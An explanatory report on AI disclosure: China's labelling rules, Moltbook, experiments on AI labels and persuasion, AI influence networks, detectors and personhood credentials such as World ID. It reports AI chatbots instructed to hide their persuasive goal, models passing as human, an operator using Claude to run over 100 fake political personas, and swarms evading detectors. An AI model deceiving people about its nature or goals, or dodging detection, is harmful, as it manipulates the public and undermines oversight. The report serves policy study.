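China attaches the label to the content, and requires platforms to look for AI material even when nobody declares it. Its *Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, in force since 1 September 2025, give duties to three groups. Companies that generate content must add a label people can notice in many cases, such as when a chatbot produces text that reads like a person's. They must also put a hidden marking in the file's metadata that identifies the content as synthetic and names the provider. Users who post AI-generated content must declare it. Platforms must then check and add their own notice, whose wording depends on the evidence:

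| What the platform finds | What its notice tells readers |
|---|---|
| The metadata identifies the file as AI-generated | The content is AI-generated |
| No such metadata, but the user declares it | The content may be AI-generated |
| Neither, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI | The content is suspected to be AI-generated |

The measures forbid people from maliciously removing, altering, forging or hiding labels. They leave penalties to existing laws. A user can ask a provider for a copy without the visible label, but the provider must first explain the user's duty to declare it and then keep a record for at least six months.

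These rules would have required the Zurich researchers to declare every comment, even though a person had reviewed each one. That is stricter than Reddit's policy and than the EU's guidelines, which do not require a notice for messages that a human has properly reviewed and sent. Undeclared comments would still be almost as hard to detect in China as elsewhere, because text pasted into a comment box has no file metadata and the platform would have to guess from the writing. A wrong guess could put a "suspected" notice on a real person's description of an assault. The measures also do not cover an agent that only likes posts or follows accounts, because it produces no content to label.

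In 2026 China added rules for AI services that imitate a human personality and form emotional relationships with users. Its internet regulator had published a draft in December 2025 that required providers to make clear to users that they were dealing with AI. The draft also called for a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use. Like the American companion laws, these rules mainly protect the service's own users rather than people who come across its output on a forum.

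### Moltbook and people who pass as agents

Moltbook, a Reddit-like social network that the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched in January 2026, has the opposite problem. Only AI agents are supposed to post, and humans are invited to watch. Within days, screenshots of agents apparently discussing their consciousness and plans to hide from humans spread widely, and many readers took them as evidence of how AI behaves when left alone.

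The security firm Wiz found in February that the site had no way to tell whether an "agent" was AI, so a person could post as one by sending an ordinary web request. Wiz also found an exposed database showing that about 17,000 people owned the site's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. Owners had to claim an agent by posting a code from their X account, but this linked the agent to that account without showing who or what wrote its posts.

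People may therefore have written some of the alarming posts as jokes or advertisements. Even a genuine agent could have been following its owner's instruction to write something sinister. Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026.

Reddit's human checks are weak because a verified person can post a comment that an AI wrote. Proving that a post comes from an AI is hard for much the same reason, since a person can dictate what an agent posts. An AI provider could sign its model's outputs to show that the model produced the words, but the signature would not show whether the idea came from the model or from the agent's owner. For someone trying to learn from Moltbook how agents behave when nobody directs them, the origin of the idea matters more than whether a model worded it.

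## Experiments on what happens when people are told

A disclosure rule could help people who deal with AI agents make informed choices, such as whether to keep talking or how much to reveal. It could also make them harder to persuade, or deter others from using AI to deceive them. Experiments bear on all three aims, and the same notice can achieve one but not another.

### Whether people can tell without a notice

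A notice informs people only if they did not already know they were dealing with AI. Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen tested whether people can tell an AI from a person, using a method that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, each interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and an AI at the same time, then said which was the person, so guessing would be right half the time.

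Nearly 500 people took part. When the researchers instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular human character, interrogators picked it as the human 73% of the time, far more often than they picked the real person. Without that instruction, they picked it only 36% of the time. The models could pass in five-minute conversations and, in a separate replication, in 15-minute ones. Whoever sets up an agent therefore has a lot of control over whether people recognise it as AI, and a fraudster has more reason than an honest user to make it pass as human.

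These interrogators knew that one of their partners was an AI, but few people consider that possibility when they join an online discussion. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) put 786 people into online teams of three to do creative writing, discuss an ethical dilemma or rank items in a survival exercise. The researchers did not disclose that some teammates were AI agents. Afterwards, participants identified 32% of the AI teammates and 28% of the human teammates as AI, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

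The conversations contained clues that let software tell the AI agents from the humans very accurately, but participants relied on the wrong ones, such as fast or fluent replies. Those who knew more about AI did no better. By contrast, *Identity from the Outside* (2026) reports that in earlier Turing tests, judges did better if they had practice or were familiar with language models. The difference may be because those judges could spend the whole conversation probing their partner, while Yan's participants had a task to finish.

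AI agents are easier to identify when people can hear or see them. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a Turing test for speech, human judges classified 73% of dialogues correctly, while nine AI models given the same task averaged 45%. In *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (2026), 80.5% of people who had a video conversation with an AI agent said they realised within ten seconds that it was an AI, often because of unnatural movement or an odd voice. But the researchers revealed that the agent was an AI by asking how long people took to realise it, so some may have overestimated how quickly they knew.

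A notice meant to inform people's choices therefore adds most in text and least in video. Phone calls fall somewhere in between, and a busy host is unlikely to recognize an AI as well as judges who are listening for one.

### Whether an AI label makes people harder to persuade

Four recent experiments compared how much the same AI changed people's minds when those people had different information about who was speaking. In each one, participants rated their opinion from 0 to 100 before and after the AI tried to persuade them.

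Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message supporting a little-discussed policy, such as paying college athletes. One group read that an "expert AI model" had generated the message, another read that a human policy expert had written it, and a third was told nothing about the author.

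The other three experiments used live conversations. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, had a chatbot argue with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief they held. They told some participants that the chatbot was an AI and others that it was an "expert". Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, did much the same with COVID-19 conspiracy theories. Their 554 participants, from the United States and Britain, all had negative attitudes towards the vaccine. To make the "human" version believable, the researchers invented a backstory, such as a journalist in training, and added delays and spelling mistakes.

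*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested the EU's approach in the week before Article 50 took effect. A chatbot tried to persuade 1,500 British adults to support one of 60 policies. One group saw no notice. A second saw an "AI-generated" label before the chat and a banner throughout it. A third saw the same label and a card quoting the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to hide its goal.

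| Experiment | Comparison | Average change in opinion | Difference the information made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | AI label or no label | 9.7 points across all groups | 0.1 points more with the label (95% interval: 1.7 less to 2.0 more) |
| Boissin and colleagues | "AI" or "expert" | 10 points for conspiracy theories, 5 for other beliefs | No significant difference |
| Ballot and colleagues | "AI" or "human" | 7 points with "AI", 13 with "human" | 5.9 points less with "AI" (95% interval: 2.6 to 9.2 less) |
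| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | AI label or no label | 13.1 points with the label, 12.6 without | 0.1 points more with the label, after adjustment (90% interval: 2.0 less to 2.1 more) |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | AI label with instructions, or AI label alone | 6.3 points with instructions, 13.1 without | 6.8 points less with instructions (95% interval: 4.4 to 9.3 less) |

The two comparisons between a label and no label are the most useful for judging a disclosure law, because the law would add a label where there was none. Both found almost no effect, and each makes an effect of more than about two points unlikely.

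The obvious explanation for Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's result is that 98–99% of participants in every group knew they were talking to an AI. They learned nothing new from the label, so the experiment cannot show how it would affect people who would otherwise have been fooled. Gallegos and colleagues' result is better evidence, because only 31% of their unlabelled group thought AI had written the message, while 39% thought a human had. Of those who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, but the labelled group found the message just as persuasive. However, the word "expert" in the label may have helped keep the message persuasive, and the study tested only single messages on topics few people feel strongly about.

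Ballot and colleagues' experiment is the main evidence on the other side. They acknowledge that, because they removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, the "human" group may have ended up with more trusting people than the "AI" group. This may not account for the whole difference, because Boissin and colleagues still found no effect when they left out their own doubters. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people have become warier of AI and care more about who is speaking when the subject is their own health. Their participants did see the "AI" as less neutral than the "human".

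If this interpretation is right, an AI label can make people harder to persuade about personal matters. That resistance did not protect anyone in this experiment, because the chatbot was arguing against COVID-19 conspiracy theories, and people who knew it was an AI kept more of their confidence in those theories.

### Disclosing the purpose as well as the AI

In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, a notice quoting the chatbot's instructions roughly halved the chatbot's effect. People who saw this notice also argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative, though they were not significantly angrier. They did not leave early, and on average they wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no notice.

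*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports a similar result. People who were strongly warned that a chatbot was politically biased found it less persuasive, by 0.31 standard deviations, which researchers usually regard as a fairly small effect. The warning also slightly lowered their trust in AI chatbots in general, so a warning about one chatbot could make people warier of others that don't warrant it.

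Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study is the best evidence that disclosure can reduce persuasion, but an honest agent's notice might have a much smaller effect. The card in the study revealed the chatbot's position, its method and its order to conceal its goal all at once, so the researchers could not separate the effects of the three. Learning about the order to conceal may have caused much of the drop in persuasion, and a tenant's agent that openly asks for lower rent has no such order to reveal.

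The result is also relevant to the European Commission's view that agents should name the person they act for. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr presented the chat to all three groups as outreach from "a campaign promoting this policy". People who saw only the AI label therefore knew roughly whom the chatbot represented, and it still moved them by 13 points. Naming the principal may help people decide whom to hold responsible, but it might not make them much harder to persuade unless they also learn what the agent has been told to do.

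A purpose notice is also reliable only if the company that writes it is honest. In the experiment, the researchers supplied the card and quoted the real instructions. A dishonest campaign could describe its chatbot as offering "balanced information", so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such notices to be binding and open to audit.

### Sales calls and cooperation games

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared 15 combinations of AI model and conversation style, and found that how well a combination changed people's attitudes did not predict how well it changed their behaviour. In a second study, giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their attitudes but the worst way to get them to sign a petition. An AI label could therefore affect whether people buy, sign or cooperate even if it doesn't change their opinions.

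Two experiments from 2019 measured behaviour, and both found disclosure had a large effect. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a sales call from a chatbot or a human worker. Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as much as proficient workers and about four times as much as inexperienced ones. Telling customers before the conversation that they would be talking to a chatbot cut purchases by more than 79.7%, which would leave the chatbot selling about as much as an inexperienced worker.

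Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Hang-ups alone did not account for the lost sales. Sales fell less among customers who had used AI before, and when the disclosure came late. Late disclosure protects the seller's income, but customers get the information too late to use it. The EU requires disclosure by the first interaction.

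Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, had 698 people play the prisoner's dilemma with a person or a bot. In each round of this game, both players choose whether to cooperate. They do well if both cooperate, but each is tempted to take advantage of the other. The researchers told about half of the participants the truth about their partner and lied to the rest, which let them separate the effect of how the bot played from the effect of being told the partner was a bot.

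The bot was slightly better than people at getting its partner to cooperate. But participants who thought they were playing a bot cooperated about ten percentage points less, which erased the advantage. They did not become more cooperative over 50 rounds, even when the bot treated them well. The researchers told another 190 people that players do better if they treat the bot as human, but this made no difference. The participants' suspicion also reduced their own earnings, since those who cooperated more tended to earn more.

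Later evidence supports the direction of these results more than their size. Some businesses hung up on Meta's calling agent, which fits the sales result, although some of those calls may have failed for other reasons. Far more people have used AI now than in 2019, so Luo and colleagues' finding about experienced customers suggests that the drop would be smaller than 80% today.

The 2019 results are also compatible with the newer persuasion experiments. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required everyone to exchange at least two rounds of messages with the chatbot, whereas someone who answers a sales call can hang up early. A label may affect how long people listen to an AI more than how they judge the arguments they hear. If so, the label helps people decide how much time to spend.

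### What disclosure costs honest users

Disclosure can also harm the person who used the AI. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The Transparency Dilemma*, ran 13 experiments on whether people trust someone less after learning that they used AI for their work. As Ober (2025) reports in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, more than 5,000 people took part, and trust fell in every experiment:

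| Who disclosed AI use | Who judged them | Drop in trust |
|---|---|---|
| A professor who used it for grading | Students | 16% |
| A firm that used it in advertisements | Investors | 18% |
| A graphic designer | Clients | 20% |

Disclosing AI use reduced trust even when the person explained that they had used AI only for proofreading or that a human had checked the result. It made no difference whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. The loss of trust was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate.

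Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins found a similar "AI penalty" in a survey experiment in which 547 people judged messages that AI had written or helped to write. A tenant whose agent emails the landlord about a broken boiler, for example, may lose some goodwill by disclosing that an AI wrote the email, even if every word is true. People who need the help, such as those writing in a second language, lose the most.

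A short notice about AI may reduce readers' trust less than a detailed one. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), news readers who saw a one-line notice trusted an article about as much as readers who saw none. Those who saw a detailed notice trusted the article less and were less willing to subscribe, but they also checked sources the most. About two-thirds of participants preferred the detailed notice, and most of the others wanted to be able to ask for details.

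### Whether the penalty deters deception

Schilke and Reimann warn in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* that the loss of trust from disclosing AI use could encourage people to hide it and affect only those who comply. Ballot and colleagues likewise note that their result gives malicious actors another reason to pass their chatbots off as human.

In Schilke and Reimann's 2025 experiments, however, trust fell further when a third party exposed a person's AI use than when the person admitted it. Whether this deters people from hiding their AI use depends on how likely they are to be found out. Suppose a designer would lose 20% of a client's trust by disclosing and, for illustration, 40% if the client found out some other way. She would do better on average by keeping quiet if the chance of the client finding out were below 50%. Participants in Yan and colleagues' study could not tell AI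 teammates from human ones, which suggests that the chance is often much lower in text.

A disclosure law can change this calculation by adding a fine, but the fine also matters only if somebody detects the violation. Public anger could add pressure. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who saw the chatbot's instructions considered the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. The AI label alone had no such effect. These were survey answers, though, and a campaign that expects this reaction may withhold its instructions unless it has to disclose them.

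### Notices that people see every day

Most of these experiments showed people a notice once. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's label was hard to miss, and 97.8% of the people who saw only that label remembered it. The two researchers caution that even the more effective notice, about the chatbot's purpose, may lose some of its effect as people get used to it. The European Commission is concerned that the same could happen with reminders.

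Asking people whether they saw a notice may also overstate how many read it. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, 29.5% of the group shown no AI label said they remembered one, probably because they had recognised the chatbot and assumed it was labelled. A better test of notice fatigue would follow the same people for weeks, then change the notice, for example by naming a different principal, and see who spotted the change.

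Frequent labels could also lead people to assume that unlabelled messages come from humans, as a restaurant host might after getting used to AI callers announcing themselves. Gallegos and colleagues' experiment cannot test this, because each participant read only one message. But it suggests the mistake might have little effect, since messages labelled as human moved people only about one point more than those labelled as AI, a difference that could be chance. Ballot and colleagues' results suggest the difference could be closer to six points in a conversation about health. If most honest agents follow a labelling rule and most dishonest ones ignore it, the rule could therefore make people easier for dishonest agents to sway on the subjects that matter most to them.

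### Reminders for users of companion chatbots

Several US states require companion chatbots to keep reminding users that they are not human. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that these reminders could be ineffective or even harmful. UW-Milwaukee (2026) identifies their work as an opinion paper, and it gives reasons for concern but does not measure the reminders' effect.

One reason is that most of these users already know they are talking to a chatbot. In a statement quoted by The Independent, Laestadius called it a mistake to assume that reminders will do much for people who "knowingly seek out a chatbot for conversation". These users may still confide in the chatbot, and MSUToday (2026) cites decades of research showing that sharing intimate details can strengthen attachment. Reminders might then increase the dependence that lawmakers want to prevent.

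Reminders may also distress users. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes a "bittersweet paradox", in which users take comfort from a companion but are sad that it is not human. A lonely person may feel lonelier each time the chatbot reminds them of this. The researchers fear that in extreme cases a reminder could contribute to suicidal thoughts, and they point to a young person who had written of wanting to join a chatbot before dying. One death cannot establish the effect of reminders, but it is a good reason to test them carefully before requiring them every few hours.

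An opinion article in Undark (2025) instead calls for frequent reminders during emotionally sensitive conversations that the user is talking to an AI, along with a statement of the chatbot's limits. It also says that when a user shows signs of psychosis or self-harm, the chatbot should stop reinforcing delusions and direct the user to human support.

The two sides have different users in mind. A reminder tells something new to a user who has come to believe that the chatbot is a person, but not to one who is lonely and knows it is a chatbot. A reminder on a timer goes to both, whereas the EU's guidelines also require a chatbot to say it is AI when the conversation suggests that the user is confused. That seems the better trigger, although it depends on the chatbot recognising confusion. A reminder that also mentions a friend or a helpline may be kinder than one that says only "I am not human".

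### Why people may be entitled to know anyway

Disclosure can be worth requiring even if it changes nobody's mind. A patient has a right to know who is operating on her, whether or not she would have chosen another surgeon. Similarly, a person who hears "I am an AI agent" can decide what to say, whether to ask for a human and whether to stay on the line. If she then listens and agrees, the decision is more her own than if someone had fooled her.

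Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues measured what is lost when bots disclose their nature, but they still argue that people themselves must decide whether bots may hide it, since anything else would violate people's autonomy and dignity. A bot can't ask permission at the start of each conversation, because asking would reveal that it is a bot. People would instead have to agree in advance to a general policy that allows deception in some settings. The researchers compare this with orchestras that audition musicians behind a screen, where the jury accepts knowing less in order to choose better. Unlike a person talking to a hidden bot, though, the jury can see the screen and knows what information it lacks.

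Nature Middle East (2019) interviewed the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt about that experiment. He would make a right to know the default in most situations, or at least wherever an interaction could cause material or psychological harm. He suggests that efficiency is a poor reason to override this right, because the benefits of dealing with another person are hard to quantify and easy to lose.

This defence is strongest where people cannot tell for themselves whether they are dealing with an AI, as in Yan and colleagues' team chats, and weakest where almost everyone already knows. It also supports a short first notice more than repeated reminders. It does not settle who should bear the harm from disclosure. The landlord's right to know that an agent wrote to him is a good reason for the tenant to tell him, but she loses his trust by doing so.

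## Networks of false accounts and the proposal to verify people instead

The Zurich researchers read every comment before one of their accounts posted it. Commercial operators can run more accounts with much less human effort. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes an unnamed operator that sold political influence to clients in several countries. The operator used Anthropic's Claude models to run more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook.

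### How the influence service used Claude

The operator gave each account a persona with its own political alignment. It used Claude to decide whether each persona should like, share, comment on or ignore real users' posts, depending on what the client wanted. Claude also wrote the comments in suitable languages and prepared prompts for image generators. Labels on AI-written text would not have covered the likes, which the European Commission's guidelines exempt from marking.

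Anthropic found the operator by looking for misuse of its own models. It used software that summarises large numbers of conversations to reveal patterns, and classifiers that check users' requests and Claude's answers. It then banned the operator from Claude, but such a ban does not by itself remove any accounts from X or Facebook. This kind of detection works only when the operator sends its instructions to a company that monitors for misuse, so someone who downloads a model and runs it on their own computers can avoid it.

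The personas engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their content went viral. Anthropic thinks the operator preferred to promote moderate political views over a long period rather than try to go viral. The engagement figure is a poor measure of influence because it may include people who never noticed a like from a persona. Anthropic did not report whether anybody changed their mind. It thought the messages resembled those of state-affiliated campaigns but could not confirm that a state was involved.

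### What AI swarms could do and what earlier campaigns achieved

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025; published in *Science* in 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues expect larger and more independent operations. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, and adapt to people's responses as they go. A swarm also needs little human oversight and can work across several platforms. The influence service had lasting personas on two platforms, but Anthropic describes operations of this kind as only semi-autonomous.

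The main concern is that a network of false accounts can look like a crowd of separate people, and a crowd's combined judgement is useful only if its members judge independently. Such a network could also harass a journalist until she stops publishing, with abuse that appears to come from unconnected strangers.

Some operators may be targeting AI models as well as people. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network publishes the same articles on hundreds of websites that few humans visit. Schroeder and colleagues think the network mainly targets the software that collects training data, which would let false stories reach people later through a chatbot's answers.

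The best evidence against large effects predates generative AI. Russia's Internet Research Agency paid people to run false Twitter accounts during the 2016 US election. According to a 2023 study by Eady and colleagues, which Schroeder and colleagues cite, 1% of users saw 70% of the agency's content, and the campaign had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout.

Schroeder and colleagues reply that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, which those measures would not capture. They add that human staff can write and test only a limited number of messages, while a swarm could run millions of small experiments and keep whatever works. AI can persuade people under the right conditions. In some of the experiments on AI labels, single conversations moved opinions by around ten points.

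But the participants in those experiments had agreed to read or talk. A false account on a social network must first attract the attention of someone who does not already agree with it, and making text easier to produce does not guarantee that. Schroeder and colleagues present the harms to democracy as conditional and do not measure how a real swarm affected votes or opinions. The case for acting now therefore rests on what swarms could plausibly do, and there is not yet good evidence that one has changed an election.

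### The arithmetic of labels and detectors

Suppose a platform has 10,000 accounts, and AI runs 3,000 of them. A law requires labels on AI accounts, and operators label 80% of them, or 2,400. The other 600 make up about 8% of the 7,600 accounts without a label.

This is an improvement for readers who want to avoid AI, because a randomly chosen account had a 30% chance of being AI before the law. However, apart from a few that somebody forgot to label, the remaining 600 belong to operators who refused to label them. A business that sells fake supporters has to refuse, since no client will pay for a supporter with "AI" beside its name. If compliance rose to 95%, only about 2% of unlabelled accounts would be AI, but readers might trust unlabelled accounts even more.

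The platform could use a detector to look for the remaining accounts. Suppose 2% of its 10,000 accounts are AI, and the detector catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 5% of people. It flags 190 of the 200 AI accounts and 490 of the 9,800 people, so only 190 of its 680 flags, or about 28%, are correct.

The flags are wrong so often because people vastly outnumber AI accounts. The same detector would do much better on a platform with more AI accounts:

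| Accounts the detector checks | AI accounts it flags | People it flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 accounts, 2% AI | 190 | 490 | 28% |
| 7,600 unlabelled accounts, about 8% AI | 570 | 350 | 62% |
| 10,000 accounts, 30% AI | 2,850 | 350 | 89% |

On the platform with 2% AI accounts, 90% of flags would be correct only if the detector wrongly flagged no more than about one person in 460. How much these errors matter depends on what happens after a flag. If each flagged user only has to touch a fingerprint sensor, as some do on Reddit, the 490 people wrongly flagged lose a few seconds. If the platform closes every flagged account, it silences those 490 people to remove 190 AI accounts.

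These figures also hold only if the detector catches a determined operator as easily as a careless one. Many detectors look for accounts that behave suspiciously alike, for example by posting the same text at the same time. Schroeder and colleagues warn that swarms can evade these detectors by varying their slang, profile pictures and posting times.

They still recommend constant detection, because it raises an operator's costs even if it misses some accounts. They want outsiders to audit it, since platforms can earn more when fake accounts inflate engagement. They also suggest an optional "AI shield" that would let users hide posts likely to come from a swarm, though it would sometimes hide real people's posts for the reasons above.

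### How a personhood credential works

Adler and colleagues propose giving people a way to prove that they are people, so that a platform does not have to identify every AI. A debating forum, for example, could ask anyone who wants to join for a "personhood credential". These credentials rely on secure cryptography and on AI being unable to pass as a person offline.

A person seeking a credential first goes to an issuer, such as her country's tax agency, which checks that she is a real person and has not already received one from it. The issuer could rely on an identity document, a biometric such as an iris scan, or vouching by people who have already been verified. Vouching is better at showing that she exists than that she has only one credential, because two separate groups of friends could each vouch for her.

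Her phone then creates a private key and a matching public key. The issuer adds the public key to its list of valid keys. It can record that it has issued a credential for her tax number without recording which key on the list is hers.

When she joins the forum, her phone sends it a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here, the statement is that she holds a private key matching one of the public keys on the list. If the list has five million keys, the proof shows that she is one of five million people but not which one.

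The forum also needs to know whether she has joined before. Her phone therefore calculates a code, called a nullifier, from her secret key and the forum's name. In simplified notation:

N = H(k, s)

Here, k is her secret key, s is the name of the service, and H is a function that is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. The same key and service always produce the same code, so the forum will recognise her if she tries to open a second account. A dating site would receive a completely different code, so the two sites could not link her accounts by comparing records. The zero-knowledge proof also shows that she calculated the code correctly, so she cannot make up a new one.

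The forum can now limit how many accounts each person has. It might allow one, or three so that people can keep their hobbies separate. If it bans someone for abuse, that person cannot use the same credential to return under another name.

Credentials should also expire or require the holder to be verified again. Expiry is especially useful if the issuer has not recorded which credential belongs to whom, because the issuer may be unable to cancel a credential on a lost phone. The holder can wait for it to expire and then get a replacement.

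Adler and colleagues want several issuers, each giving a person at most one credential. Suppose a forum accepts five issuers and allows one account per credential. One person could open five accounts, so somebody who wanted 100 accounts would need credentials from at least 20 people. With a single issuer they would need credentials from 100 people, but anyone that issuer rejected would have no other way to get one.

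### World ID and its extension to agents

World ID is probably the best-known system of this type. The project behind it is World, formerly Worldcoin, whose co-founders include Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. According to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026), about 17.9 million people had signed up by April 2026, roughly 1.1 million of them in North America. The total is up from the 6 million that Worldcoin reported in July 2024, but is still only about one person in 450 worldwide.

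Users can verify themselves with a selfie, a government identity document, or an in-person iris scan by a device called an "orb". Each service decides which check it requires. Some checks are much less reliable than others, because AI can produce convincing selfies and pictures of identity documents, as Adler and colleagues warned in 2024. A "verified human" badge is therefore hard to interpret unless people know which check the service used.

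The version of World ID released in April 2026 creates a separate proof for each service and a one-time code for each verification. Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations* explains that this is meant to stop services from tracking a user between sites. One of the new uses goes beyond proving personhood and checks for a particular person. World says that its tool for Zoom compares the image from a user's orb visit with a new selfie and the live video to confirm that the expected person is on the call. That could stop a fraudster who imitates a company's finance director.

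In March 2026 World launched AgentKit, which lets verified people share their proof of personhood with AI agents. Snow (2026), in *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents*, noted the irony that a company founded to protect humans from bots was now helping bots use a person's proof of humanity. What World calls a "human-backed agent" can prove that a unique person stands behind it without revealing who that is, according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*.

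To set this up, the user registers the agent's digital wallet, which can make payments and sign messages. Browserbase, which provides web browsers for agents, says a registry called AgentBook links the wallet to a person who has visited an orb. When the agent contacts a participating service, the service sends a challenge, which the agent signs with its wallet.

The service can then count people instead of agents. The search company Exa gives each verified person 100 free requests a month, according to its *What is AgentKit?* A person's agents share that allowance, so starting more agents does not provide more free requests.

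A service could also limit use by charging for it, which may be enough for web searches. Charging works less well for concert tickets priced below what resellers can get. In DefiLlama's *World Foundation Research Engineer on Agentic Coding and proof-of-human*, the engineer argues that agents able to pay for themselves could buy up scarce goods, so fair access requires a limit per person.

World demonstrated this kind of limit with a sale of 500 hats. Unchained reports that agents found the shop and completed the orders, but each verified person could get only one hat, no matter how many agents they ran. Buyers in four countries claimed all 500. The sale showed that the counting worked, but few people would go to the trouble of buying a stranger's credential for a second hat. Concert tickets will be a harder test. The band Thirty Seconds to Mars plans to reserve some for verified people on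 its 2027 tour.

Larger companies are also interested. The login company Okta plans a product that would let services check whether an agent acts on behalf of a person and limit each person's agent traffic. Singal (2026) reported in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* that World introduced tools for banks in October 2026, including agent verification.

### Sold and lent credentials

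An operator who cannot invent people can try to pay real people to verify accounts. Human workers already solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep bots out, on behalf of bots for a fraction of a cent each. Adler and colleagues expect similar "authentication farms" to appear if services accept credentials without limits, with workers verifying one account after another and handing the accounts over to AI.

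They reply that a limit per person makes this much more expensive. On a forum that allows one account per credential, each new persona requires another willing person. If renting a credential costs $20, a network of 100 personas would cost $2,000, which a commercial influence service could easily pass on to its client, while 100,000 personas would cost $2 million. Personhood credentials are therefore better at preventing enormous networks than ones the size of the operation Anthropic found.

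The seller might also be discouraged by the risk of losing her own access, since she can no longer use her credential on the forum if it bans the account. But she loses nothing if she never wanted to use the forum, and the system's privacy protections prevent the forum from warning other sites about her, so she could continue using her credential everywhere else.

Requiring holders to repeat the original check would make renting less convenient, because the operator would need the same people to return. Frequent checks would also annoy honest users, and each new iris scan or document check is another chance to collect their data.

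### People who cannot get one

Adler and colleagues cite a figure of about 850 million people without an official identity document. Refugees may struggle to obtain or keep a credential based on such a document. Older people may find the technology difficult, and people who change their name or citizenship could lose access while an agency updates their records.

Biometric systems could include many people without documents, since nearly everyone has irises or fingerprints, but Adler and colleagues note that these systems can be less accurate for some demographic groups. They would prefer services to accept several types of credential and keep basic access open to everyone. They add that about 3.3 billion people have no official digital identity for online transactions, so an easily available personhood credential could let some of them use services that currently exclude them.

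Keeping the credential optional reduces the harm to people without one but does not remove it. A forum might let everyone post but show verified users' posts first, so few people would see posts from unverified users. Readers might also dismiss those posts as the work of bots. Only one person in 450 has a World ID, so not having one is no reason for suspicion, and a service that treated it as suspicious would mostly penalise real people.

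### Surveillance

A dissident may stop posting if she fears that a credential links her posts to her name, even if the cryptography works perfectly, because she has no practical way to check it. Adler and colleagues consider it an open question how non-experts could confirm that issuers keep their privacy promises.

The design protects anonymity better than uploading a passport, because neither the issuer nor the forum learns which person wrote a post. A careless issuer could still undermine this protection, for example by recording exactly when it issued each credential, which might link a key to a person's appointment. The credential also does not prevent other tracking, such as a website recognising the user's browser.

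AI makes any leaked connection more dangerous. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) describes a consultant for Mali's security authorities who used Claude to build a system that collects data from mobile operators and compiles dossiers on people. In another case, Iranian actors used Claude to build a browser extension that harvested people's identities from social networks. Neither operation needed a personhood credential, so avoiding one would not have protected the targets. However, a badly designed credential could give such systems another source of data.

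AgentKit may also make users easier to track. If an agent uses the same registered wallet everywhere, services could compare wallet addresses and link its activity across them, even without knowing whom it works for. Using separate wallets might not prevent this if the registry links them all to the same anonymous person.

Adler and colleagues' strongest reply is that if platforms can no longer tell people from AI, they may demand government identification from everyone, which would be worse for dissidents than personhood credentials. That is a good reason to prefer the credentials where a service needs to count people, but it does not justify requiring them on sites that have no such need.

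### The power of issuers

An issuer can decide who counts as a person online and which services may check its credentials. A government could refuse credentials to its critics or block a foreign issuer's equipment. Several governments have restricted Worldcoin's data collection, saying it broke local laws, though some later lifted the restrictions.

An issuer could also create credentials for people who don't exist. Because nobody can trace how a credential is used, a forum would have trouble distinguishing 10,000 fraudulent credentials from 10,000 real newcomers. Adler and colleagues suggest independent audits, published software and oversight by a group of organisations, similar to the body that coordinates internet domain names. Outsiders can examine the published design of an iris scanner, but they cannot be sure that each device matches it.

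With several issuers, people can leave one they distrust, but a forum that accepts five issuers is exposed to fraud at any of them. Dropping a careless issuer would lock out that issuer's honest customers.

Some issuers, including Worldcoin, have tied their systems to a cryptocurrency, which gives them a financial reason to increase sign-ups that is unrelated to careful checking. PYMNTS's *World Foundation Raises $52 Million as AI Drives Demand for ID Solutions* (2026) reports new funding to extend World ID to companies, consumers and agents. Altman's position is especially awkward because OpenAI's products increase demand for World's. Adler and several co-authors worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, though they state that it does not endorse World ID or any other system.

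### Verified people who use agents

Like Reddit's human checks, a personhood credential does not show who is typing. Someone can verify an account on a dating site and then let an AI agent conduct every conversation. The "verified human" badge would make the deception worse by making that person's matches more confident that they were talking to a human.

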